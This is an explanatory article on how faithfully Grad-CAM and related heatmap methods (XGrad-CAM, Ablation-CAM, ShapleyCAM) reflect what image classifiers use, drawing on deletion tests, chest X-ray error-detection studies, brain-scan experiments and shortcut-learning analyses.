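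Deleting maps one at a time can also miss evidence that several maps share. Suppose two maps have means of 3 each, and the score is

$$y = 10 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(10 - 5(x_1+x_2)\big)$$

Deleting both maps takes the score to 0, but deleting either one alone leaves it at 10, so Ablation-CAM would give each map a weight of zero. In *FD-CAM*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) found groups of very similar feature maps in VGG-16 and chose to switch whole groups off together. For each map, they delete the 5% of maps most similar to it, then run the network with only that group switched on, and average the two results. This can detect evidence that the maps share, but they then rescale the result and the gradient weight to run from 0 to 1, combine them, and subtract 0.5. The sign of the final weight therefore no longer shows whether the group raised or lowered the score.

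### How large the gap is in VGG-16

Fu and colleagues state two requirements for a heatmap that gives each feature map one weight, $w_k^c$. They call the first sensitivity, although it is stricter than the earlier property of that name. The total that a map adds to the heatmap must equal the fall in the score when the map is deleted:

$$y^c - y^c_{\setminus k} = \sum_{i,j}w_k^c A_{ij}^k$$

The second, conservation, requires the whole heatmap before ReLU to add up to the class score:

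$$y^c = \sum_{i,j}\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k$$

The two requirements can conflict. In the example with shared evidence, sensitivity assigns zero to both maps, whereas conservation requires them to add up to 10. Fu and colleagues accordingly look for weights that come as close as possible to satisfying both. They leave out two terms that are hard to optimize, one for biases and one for the way that deleting a map changes the contributions of the others. Their method, XGrad-CAM, then has a simple formula:

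$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_{i,j}\frac{A_{ij}^k}{\sum_{p,q}A_{pq}^k}\,\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

XGrad-CAM's weight is still an average of the local derivatives, but positions with higher activations count for more and positions with no activation don't count. For the feature map $P$, whose contributions add up to −7, the weight changes from Grad-CAM's +1 to −1, because both active positions have a derivative of −1. For $Q$, the weight changes from 0 to 5 and the total from 0 to the correct 15.

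XGrad-CAM corrects the total for each map but may still assign it to the wrong positions. For example, if a map has two activations of 4, with derivatives of 2 and 0, the weight is 1 and each position gets 4, although the first contributed 8 and the second nothing. The formula also uses derivatives at the current activations, so it gives the wrong sign in the first two rows of the table, as Grad-CAM does.

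To see how much this matters in practice, Fu and colleagues deleted the feature maps of VGG-16's last spatial layer one at a time on ImageNet photographs. They summed the absolute differences between each map's total contribution to the heatmap and its true removal effect, then divided by the sum of the absolute removal effects. They measured the error in conservation relative to the class score.

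| Method | Error in sensitivity | Error in conservation |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.313 | 0.303 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0 | 0.145 |

Ablation-CAM's error is zero by definition. XGrad-CAM relies on slopes as much as Grad-CAM does, but its error was only 0.085, so for single maps in this layer, slope multiplied by activation must usually have been close to the effect of removing the map. Most of Grad-CAM's error of 0.313 therefore came from averaging the slopes over the whole map rather than from using slopes instead of removal.

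This makes sign reversals like the one at $x=3$ less worrying for individual maps in VGG-16. Fu and colleagues found maps for which the approximation was poor, but deleting most of these barely changed the score. However, removing one map out of 512 is a small change to the network. Hiding a region of the photograph alters hundreds of maps at once, so the slopes can change more.

A low conservation error is weaker evidence, because a heatmap that put the entire class score in an empty corner would have zero error. *Soft Local Completeness* (2025) likewise calls agreement with the total a "relatively weak requirement" that is easy to satisfy.

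### What the Shapley theorems prove

Shapley values divide credit among parts of a network whose contributions overlap. In the example with two interchangeable maps, whichever map is added first raises the score by 10, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over both orders gives each map 5. Computing this average exactly is impractical for a network, because the number of possible selections doubles with every additional part.

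*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* avoids this by replacing the network's output with an approximation. The "players" who share the credit are positions in the grid, each with its activations from all the feature maps. The paper approximates the output for any selection of positions by a straight-line extrapolation from the full set of activations. Under that approximation, adding position $j$ always changes the output by the same amount, whichever positions are already present. Its Shapley value is therefore that amount:

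$$\phi_j = \sum_k \frac{\partial U}{\partial A_j^k}\,A_j^k$$

$U$ is the output to be explained, such as the class score. HiResCAM uses this formula before its final ReLU, so the formula also covers Grad-CAM wherever the two methods coincide.

The theorem does not prove that either method finds the Shapley values of the real network. At $x=3$ in the first head of the table, the straight line gives −3, while the true Shapley value for a single player is 1. For the two interchangeable maps, the line assigns zero to each.

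A second theorem adds curvature, using the matrix of second derivatives, $H$:

$$\phi_j = \sum_k \left[\frac{\partial U}{\partial A} - \tfrac12 HA\right]_j^k A_j^k$$

The resulting method, ShapleyCAM, needs only one more backward pass than Grad-CAM. But if a network's only non-linearity is ReLU, its class score is piecewise linear. The second derivatives are then zero almost everywhere, so the correction would not change the examples above. ShapleyCAM differs from Grad-CAM on such a network only because it explains the class score plus the logarithm of the probability, and the logarithm adds some curvature.

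### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test removes pixels from the image, starting with those that are brightest in the heatmap. The program reruns the network after each step and plots the probability of the predicted class. If the heatmap highlights the pixels the network relies on, the probability falls early and the area under the curve is small. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is better. Like the occlusion comparison of 2016, both tests measure how the network responds when the image changes.

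Grad-CAM has done well in some recent tests. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, trained a small convolutional network to recognize 38 hand signs and tested its heatmaps on 200 images, with a blurred image as the baseline. Grad-CAM's deletion area was 0.081, compared with 0.211 for a random pixel order, and its insertion area was 0.888, compared with 0.605. It also beat Grad-CAM++, whose maps were tighter around the fingers but left out parts of the image that the network needed.

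Larger studies have more mixed results. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (Sahar, Madni and colleagues, 2026) used 500 ImageNet photographs for each of four networks. *Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet and several sets of plant photographs, including PlantVillage, which shows diseased leaves. The table compares Grad-CAM with the best other method in each test, excluding random order.

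| Source | Network and images | Deletion: Grad-CAM | Deletion: best other | Insertion: Grad-CAM | Insertion: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and Syfullah | Small network, hand signs | 0.081 | 0.110 | 0.888 | 0.774 |
| Sahar and colleagues | DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 0.097 | 0.089 | 0.517 | 0.582 |
| Sahar and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.093 | 0.084 | 0.508 | 0.530 |
| Dekdegue and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.182 | 0.179 | 0.612 | 0.671 |
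| Dekdegue and colleagues | ResNet-50, PlantVillage | 0.660 | 0.445 | 0.967 | 0.969 |
| Sahar and colleagues | DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.533 | 0.104 | 0.786 | 0.875 |
| Sahar and colleagues | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.585 | 0.352 | 0.628 | 0.754 |

On convolutional networks and ordinary photographs, Grad-CAM is close to the best methods at deletion. It does much worse on the two vision transformers, DINOv2 and ViT-B/16, whose activations can be negative. On PlantVillage, it had the worst deletion score of the seven methods, but its insertion score was nearly the best. In most rows, the best other method was introduced by the same paper, so small differences deserve little weight.

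The numbers are also hard to compare between studies. Grad-CAM's deletion area for ResNet-50 on ImageNet is twice as large in one study as in the other. In both studies, Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM also give different results on ResNet-50, although Fu and colleagues proved that the two methods agree on the last spatial layer of networks with global average pooling. This difference must come from the choice of layer or the code. Sahar and colleagues used the output of the final convolution, where activations can be negative. XGrad-CAM divides by the sum of a map's activations, so its weights become unstable if positive and negative activations nearly cancel.

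Random pixel order is a lenient control, since any map that covered the hand would probably beat it. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* uses a stricter one, keeping the feature maps but replacing their weights with random numbers between −1 and 1. On ResNet-50, removing the highlighted parts reduced the predicted class's probability by an average of 43.8% with Grad-CAM and 14.4% with random weights. When only the highlighted parts remained, the probability fell by 13.8% with Grad-CAM and 67.4% with random weights. These averages, taken over 50,000 photographs, are strong evidence that Grad-CAM's weights carry information about the prediction.

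### What the tests miss

A half-deleted photograph looks unlike anything in the training set. The class probability may fall because the evidence is gone, or because the network responds to grey patches and unfamiliar edges. Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2025) argue in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* that constant, averaged and blurred baselines introduce assumptions about colour, texture or frequency that don't match the network's behaviour. They study baselines for gradient-based explanations, but deletion tests fill deleted regions in the same ways.

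Tests on single-object photographs also reveal little about whether a heatmap depends on the chosen class. When Fu and colleagues hid the 20% of pixels that were brightest in each heatmap, the predicted class's probability fell most with Grad-CAM++, by 49.4%, compared with 46.9% for Grad-CAM. They then showed five people sharpened versions of the heatmaps for 100 photographs, each containing two classes, and asked which class each heatmap highlighted. The answers were right about 71% of the time for Grad-CAM and 31% for Grad-CAM++.

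After ReLU, regions that lower the score are as dark as empty background, so the heatmap does not determine which to delete first. In the three-map network, the two dark cells for "cat" are the top right, which contains strong evidence for "dog", and the empty bottom right. Deleting the two bright cells takes the probability of "cat" from 62% to 8% and then to 5%. Deleting the top right next raises it to 50%, because no evidence for either class remains, while deleting the empty cell next leaves it at 5%. The same heatmap therefore gets a deletion area of about 0.30 or 0.18, depending on how the program breaks the tie.

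Another common measure, the average drop, records how far the class's probability falls when only the highlighted parts of the image remain, and counts any increase as zero. The share of images with an increase, a separate figure, is more informative about negative evidence. When Wang and colleagues blacked out half of the pixels according to Grad-CAM's heatmaps for VGG-16, the class's output rose for 19.6% of 2,000 photographs. In those photographs, the parts that the mask hid or dimmed had lowered the output on balance, unless the masking itself caused the rise.

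## Chest X-rays and brain scans

Deletion and insertion tests average over many images, whereas a radiologist sees one heatmap beside one decision. The heatmap is meant as a safeguard, because a radiologist who sees a bright region in an implausible place can distrust the decision. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether heatmaps reveal wrong decisions.

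They trained two networks, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16, on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. DenseNet-121 is a convolutional network with global average pooling and a linear layer, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer. They tested both on 21,834 X-rays of other NIH patients, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network checked each X-ray for up to twelve findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Each finding checked on an X-ray counts as one decision, which gives 303,768 decisions per network.

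A network flags a finding when its score exceeds a threshold, which Chapagai and colleagues set using NIH data. Depending on the network and the site, between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong. The thresholds also worked poorly outside NIH. DenseNet-121 detected 42.4% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford, although it gave most Stanford patients with edema higher scores than those without. A reliable warning about individual decisions would therefore have been useful.

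### Measuring whether a heatmap looks plausible

Chapagai and colleagues summarized each heatmap by its anatomical enrichment:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the heatmap's brightness inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image's area inside the chest region}}$$

A separate program outlined the chest region, the area around the lungs and heart, on each X-ray. Enrichment is the share of the heatmap's brightness that falls inside this region, divided by the share of the image the region covers. If the region covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the brightness, the enrichment is 1.5. An even heatmap scores 1. Dividing by the area matters because hospitals frame the chest differently.

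They also checked whether the brightest point of each heatmap fell inside the outline that radiologists had drawn around the finding. For 520 findings at Stanford, they compared the networks with other radiologists who had marked them too. Grad-CAM's brightest point was inside the outline in 57.5% of cases for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for the transformer. The other radiologists' points were inside it in 88.8%.

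The results varied greatly between findings. The brightest point of DenseNet-121's heatmap fell on 96.4% of enlarged hearts at NIH, but on only 5.3% of pleural thickening cases (a thickened lining of the lung) in Hanoi. The size of the target probably matters, since the network's last feature maps have only 10 by 10 positions and a thickened lining can still be very thin.

With this head, the peak of DenseNet-121's heatmap marks the position that contributed most to the score, so a misplaced peak doesn't make the heatmap unfaithful. This isn't guaranteed for the transformer, whose Grad-CAM enrichment agreed poorly with LIME, which hides patches of the image and fits a simple model to the changes in output, and with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values for pixels. Chapagai and colleagues therefore relied on LIME and SHAP for the transformer.

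### Wrong decisions with plausible heatmaps

DenseNet-121's heatmaps were concentrated on the chest whether its flags were right or wrong. Median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both groups at every site, and fewer than 3% of flags had enrichment below 1.

Chapagai and colleagues measured how well a number separates right decisions from wrong ones by the probability that a random correct decision has a higher value than a random wrong one. A probability of 0.5 is no better than chance. The table compares enrichment with the network's confidence, measured as the score's distance from the threshold. The last column shows the effect of adding enrichment to an error detector that already used confidence and the agreement between the network's outputs for an X-ray and its mirror image. The researchers fitted the detector on half of the NIH test patients and evaluated it on the other half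 and at the other sites.

| Network and site | Confidence | Enrichment | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| ViT-B/16, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| ViT-B/16, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

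Even the most favourable confidence interval ended at 0.0104, so the data rule out an improvement of more than 0.011. A model's confidence in a flag was only a modest guide to whether the flag was right. Keeping the more confident half of DenseNet-121's flags in Hanoi reduced the share of wrong flags from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it to 50.3%, and at NIH the enrichment rule did slightly worse than keeping every flag.

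The drop of 0.023 in Hanoi occurred because the relationship between heatmap concentration and errors reversed. At NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to treat high enrichment as evidence that a flag was wrong. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated heatmaps were more often correct, and the same rule made the detector worse. Enrichment computed from LIME and SHAP shifted in the same direction, so the reversal was not specific to Grad-CAM.

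Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of the reversal to the mix of findings at each site, and their figures for infiltration (a hazy area in the lung) show how this could happen. Infiltration heatmaps were among the least concentrated at both sites. At NIH, 18% of the test X-rays were labeled with infiltration, so a flag had a reasonable chance of being right. In Hanoi, DenseNet-121 flagged infiltration on 195 X-rays, but only 58 of the 3,000 X-rays had it, so at least 137 flags were wrong. Many wrong flags with diffuse heatmaps can make concentrated heatmaps look like a sign of correctness, even if enrichment can't separate right infiltration flags from wrong ones.

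When each finding was analyzed separately, enrichment did better than chance in only three of 20 finding-site combinations for DenseNet-121 and in none of 23 for the transformer. Some predictions counted as errors at NIH may have been correct, because its labels came from automated analysis of written reports. Panels of radiologists provided the labels at the other two sites.

### The heatmap as a rearranged score

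Chapagai and colleagues also explain why a faithful heatmap may be a poor check on the decision. DenseNet-121's map before ReLU adds up to the class score minus its bias, so it shows exactly the evidence in the score, laid out by location. An independent check would need information that the network did not use, or at least a different way of interpreting the image.

Suppose a filter responds to small round shadows and has a large positive weight for "nodule". One patient has a tumour in the upper right lung, and another has a harmless shadow in the same place. If the activations are equal, the scores and heatmaps are equal too. The heatmaps correctly show what raised the score, but they can't be used to tell which patient has the tumour.

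The rearrangement adds information about location, which the score lacks. Enrichment was almost uncorrelated with confidence for flagged findings, so it could in principle have helped, but it didn't because the evidence behind a false alarm usually lay in the chest too. The transformer has no such identity between map and score, yet its results were equally poor with all three explanation methods.

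Enrichment is a crude summary because it can detect a heatmap that highlights a shoulder or a text label, but not one that highlights the wrong part of a lung. A radiologist could notice that error by comparing the heatmap with the X-ray. Chapagai and colleagues did not test how radiologists use the heatmaps, so their results are stronger evidence against this kind of automatic check than against every use by an expert.

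### Missed findings look more convincing

When a network does not flag a finding, it may have missed a case. DenseNet-121's enrichment helped distinguish missed findings from correct negatives, but the missed findings had the more concentrated heatmaps, the opposite of what one might expect. When one missed finding was paired with one correct negative, the missed finding had the more concentrated heatmap in about 78% of pairs in Hanoi, 70% at Stanford and 65% at NIH.

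Grad-CAM maps the evidence for a finding even when the network's score is too low to report it. Suppose the threshold for effusion (fluid around the lungs) is a score of 2. A missed effusion might score 1.8, mostly from a large positive total (the weighted sum of the feature maps) at the base of one lung. A healthy chest might score −4, with negative totals almost everywhere and a few weak positive ones scattered over the image. ReLU removes the negative totals, so the heatmap for the missed effusion has a distinct spot at the base of the lung, while the heatmap for the healthy chest has only the scattered positive totals.

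A concentrated heatmap beside a negative answer is therefore a reason to look again. But the distance from the threshold already identifies most of these near misses, and adding enrichment to the detector fitted at NIH improved it by less than 0.01. Refitting the detector with labelled cases from each site gave larger gains for missed findings, up to 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford. A hospital would need its own labelled X-rays for this, and Chapagai and colleagues think those would be better used to adjust the thresholds.

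### Brain scans with a known target

The X-ray study could not independently establish which parts of an image the networks used. Siegel and colleagues designed their brain scan experiment to provide that information, using about 45,000 scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study.

The researchers started with measurements such as the volume of the hippocampus. A network could estimate this volume from other parts of the brain, because the sizes of different regions are correlated. To prevent this, they computed principal components of many other regional measurements and subtracted from each target measurement whatever these components could predict. The remainder depended almost entirely on the target region, so accuracy collapsed without that region. For the brightness of the pallidum, a small structure deep in the brain, the share of variation explained fell from 74% to zero.

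For each scan, Siegel and colleagues then ranked the brain's regions by brightness in the heatmap and counted a success if the target was among the top three. With about 100 regions, a random ranking would succeed about 3% of the time. The table gives Grad-CAM's success rates at the end of each of the network's four groups of layers. SmoothGrad, the comparison method, averages the derivatives with respect to the input over several noisy copies of the scan.

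| Target | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 (last) | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 1% | 20% | 90% | 71% | 99% |
| Putamen, brightness | 2% | 28% | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Caudate, volume | 5% | 27% | 8% | 84% | 100% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 4% | 6% | 65% | 6% | 99% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 2% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 2% | 2% | 0% | 14% | 100% |
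| Orbital gyrus, area | 3% | 9% | 4% | 68% | 99% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 1% | 13% | 18% | 61% | 99% |

At the last layer, Grad-CAM found four of the eight targets in most scans, but no layer worked for all eight. A user who did not already know where the targets were could not have told which heatmaps to trust. SmoothGrad's results show that the information was available from the same networks. Siegel and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they repeated the study with a three-dimensional DenseNet-121.

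The failures have been attributed to differences between brain scans and photographs. The last feature maps are coarse and may suit large objects better than small structures with soft edges. Grad-CAM did well in a comparison on ImageNet and SmoothGrad did relatively poorly, but the comparison used object outlines as the correct answer, so it tested localization. The masking experiment on brain scans gives much better evidence about what the networks used.

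The final ReLU may partly explain the success rates of 0%, which are worse than chance and hard to explain by low resolution. Siegel and colleagues took absolute values of all the explanations to find regions that influenced the estimate, whether they raised or lowered it. For SmoothGrad, this keeps both kinds of influence. But for Grad-CAM they used pytorch-grad-cam, which normally discards negative totals, and taking absolute values afterwards can't restore them.

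Suppose a network estimates the brightness of the putamen as

$$y = 5 - 2F$$

where $F$ is the mean of a feature map that responds to dark tissue there. The estimate depends entirely on this map. Yet its gradient weight is negative, so Grad-CAM leaves the putamen dark in every scan. A map without ReLU would show whether this happened in the trained networks, but Siegel and colleagues do not report one.

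### Sign when the output is a measurement

In a classifier, a negative contribution is evidence against the chosen class. In a network that estimates a volume or an age, a negative contribution lowers the estimate, and it explains a low estimate just as a positive contribution explains a high one. Setting negative contributions to zero therefore makes little sense if the goal is to find which regions determined the estimate.

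Tests of such explanations need the same adjustment. *BEExAI* (2024), a benchmark for explanation methods, measures the absolute change in a numerical prediction when the most important inputs are hidden, because hiding them can move the prediction either way.

Contributions to a measurement have units, such as years or millimetres, but they are meaningful only relative to a reference value. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an auction in which two people bid 1,100 and 900, and the price is the higher bid. Relative to a price of zero, both bidders deserve credit, since either one alone would have produced a sale, and Shapley values give them 650 and 450. If the seller would not have accepted less than 1,000, only the extra 100 has to be explained, and the first bidder gets all the credit for it because the second bid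 was below 1,000.

The corresponding question for a brain scan might be why a network estimated an age of 70 rather than 60, or rather than 80. Grad-CAM gives the same heatmap for both questions, because subtracting a constant from the output does not change its derivatives. To explain "70 rather than 80", a heatmap would have to show signs of a younger brain, which ReLU tends to remove. Letzgus and colleagues suggest subtracting reference activations that correspond to the chosen value, so that the contributions measure the difference from that value.

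### Three different failures

A heatmap is unfaithful when it misrepresents the network's calculation. The brain scan experiment found many unfaithful heatmaps, and the chest CT maps that highlighted the heart for lung findings were also unfaithful. More accurate explanations can fix this. Detecting it requires knowing what the network used, either from exact contributions or from removing parts of the image.

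A heatmap can look odd and still be faithful to the network. If a network recognizes trains by the tracks, a faithful heatmap highlights the tracks. Similarly, if a network estimated the uncorrected volume of the hippocampus from the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, a heatmap that highlighted the ventricles would be correct.

A heatmap can also accurately show the basis for a wrong decision. If the network scores a harmless shadow as a nodule, an accurate heatmap will highlight the shadow, and a better explanation method would do the same. To find such errors, a hospital needs evidence from outside the network, such as a radiologist's reading or a follow-up scan.

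Readers can also misinterpret any heatmap. Someone who sees a bright patch on the lung may take it as proof of disease there, or as confirmation that the network is right. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomized study of clinicians in which showing explanations did not offset the harm from a systematically biased model. Researchers can make the same mistake. Siegel and colleagues used several methods to explain one network's age estimates for 142 people with multiple sclerosis. With Grad-CAM, the area around the ventricles appeared to contribute more to the estimates than in healthy people, but with SmoothGrad it appeared to contribute less, and either result would have seemed convincing alone.

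### Finding shortcuts across many scans

Heatmaps are more useful for investigating a network than for approving its individual answers. A network may learn a shortcut, a feature that accompanied the right answer in training but is not part of the disease. Chest drains are a known example on X-rays, because patients who have one are often already being treated for the condition. If heatmaps for many patients highlight the drain, researchers can test whether the network relies on it by removing it from the images.

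Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, extended this approach to shortcuts that people can't easily see. They trained a network to detect effusion on 10,000 chest X-rays, all but 50 of which showed either women with effusion or men without it. The network could therefore do well in training by recognizing the patient's sex. They trained a second network on a balanced set and a third to predict sex.

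Achara and colleagues then computed Grad-CAM heatmaps for all three networks on 1,000 test X-rays. They divided each heatmap into a grid, ranked the cells by brightness and took each cell's median rank over all the images. If the first network used sex as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble the sex-predicting network's even after accounting for what both share with the balanced network. The remaining correlation was 0.91 for ResNet-50, and it fell towards zero as they added more X-rays that broke the pattern. In a similar test with brain scans and Alzheimer's disease, the correlation was 0.89.

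Each heatmap need not be as accurate for this use, because random errors tend to cancel over many images, and comparing three networks removes some of the errors that recur in all of them. Researchers can also check the result by intervening. When Achara and colleagues weakened the suspected regions in a network that classified hair colour in portraits, accuracy for the group it classified least accurately rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. When they applied the same adjustments in random places, that group's accuracy averaged 21.1%.

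The intervention was much less effective on chest X-rays. Accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 25.9% to 30.3% with ResNet-50 and fell from 34.6% to 33.4% with InceptionV3. Achara and colleagues suggest this is because effusions vary in position, so a fixed adjustment can't target the shortcut well. Their method also requires roughly aligned images, records of each patient's sex and a suspected shortcut to look for. A high correlation describes the network's behaviour over the whole set of images, so it can be a reason to retrain the network but can't show whether the answer for a particular patient is wrong.
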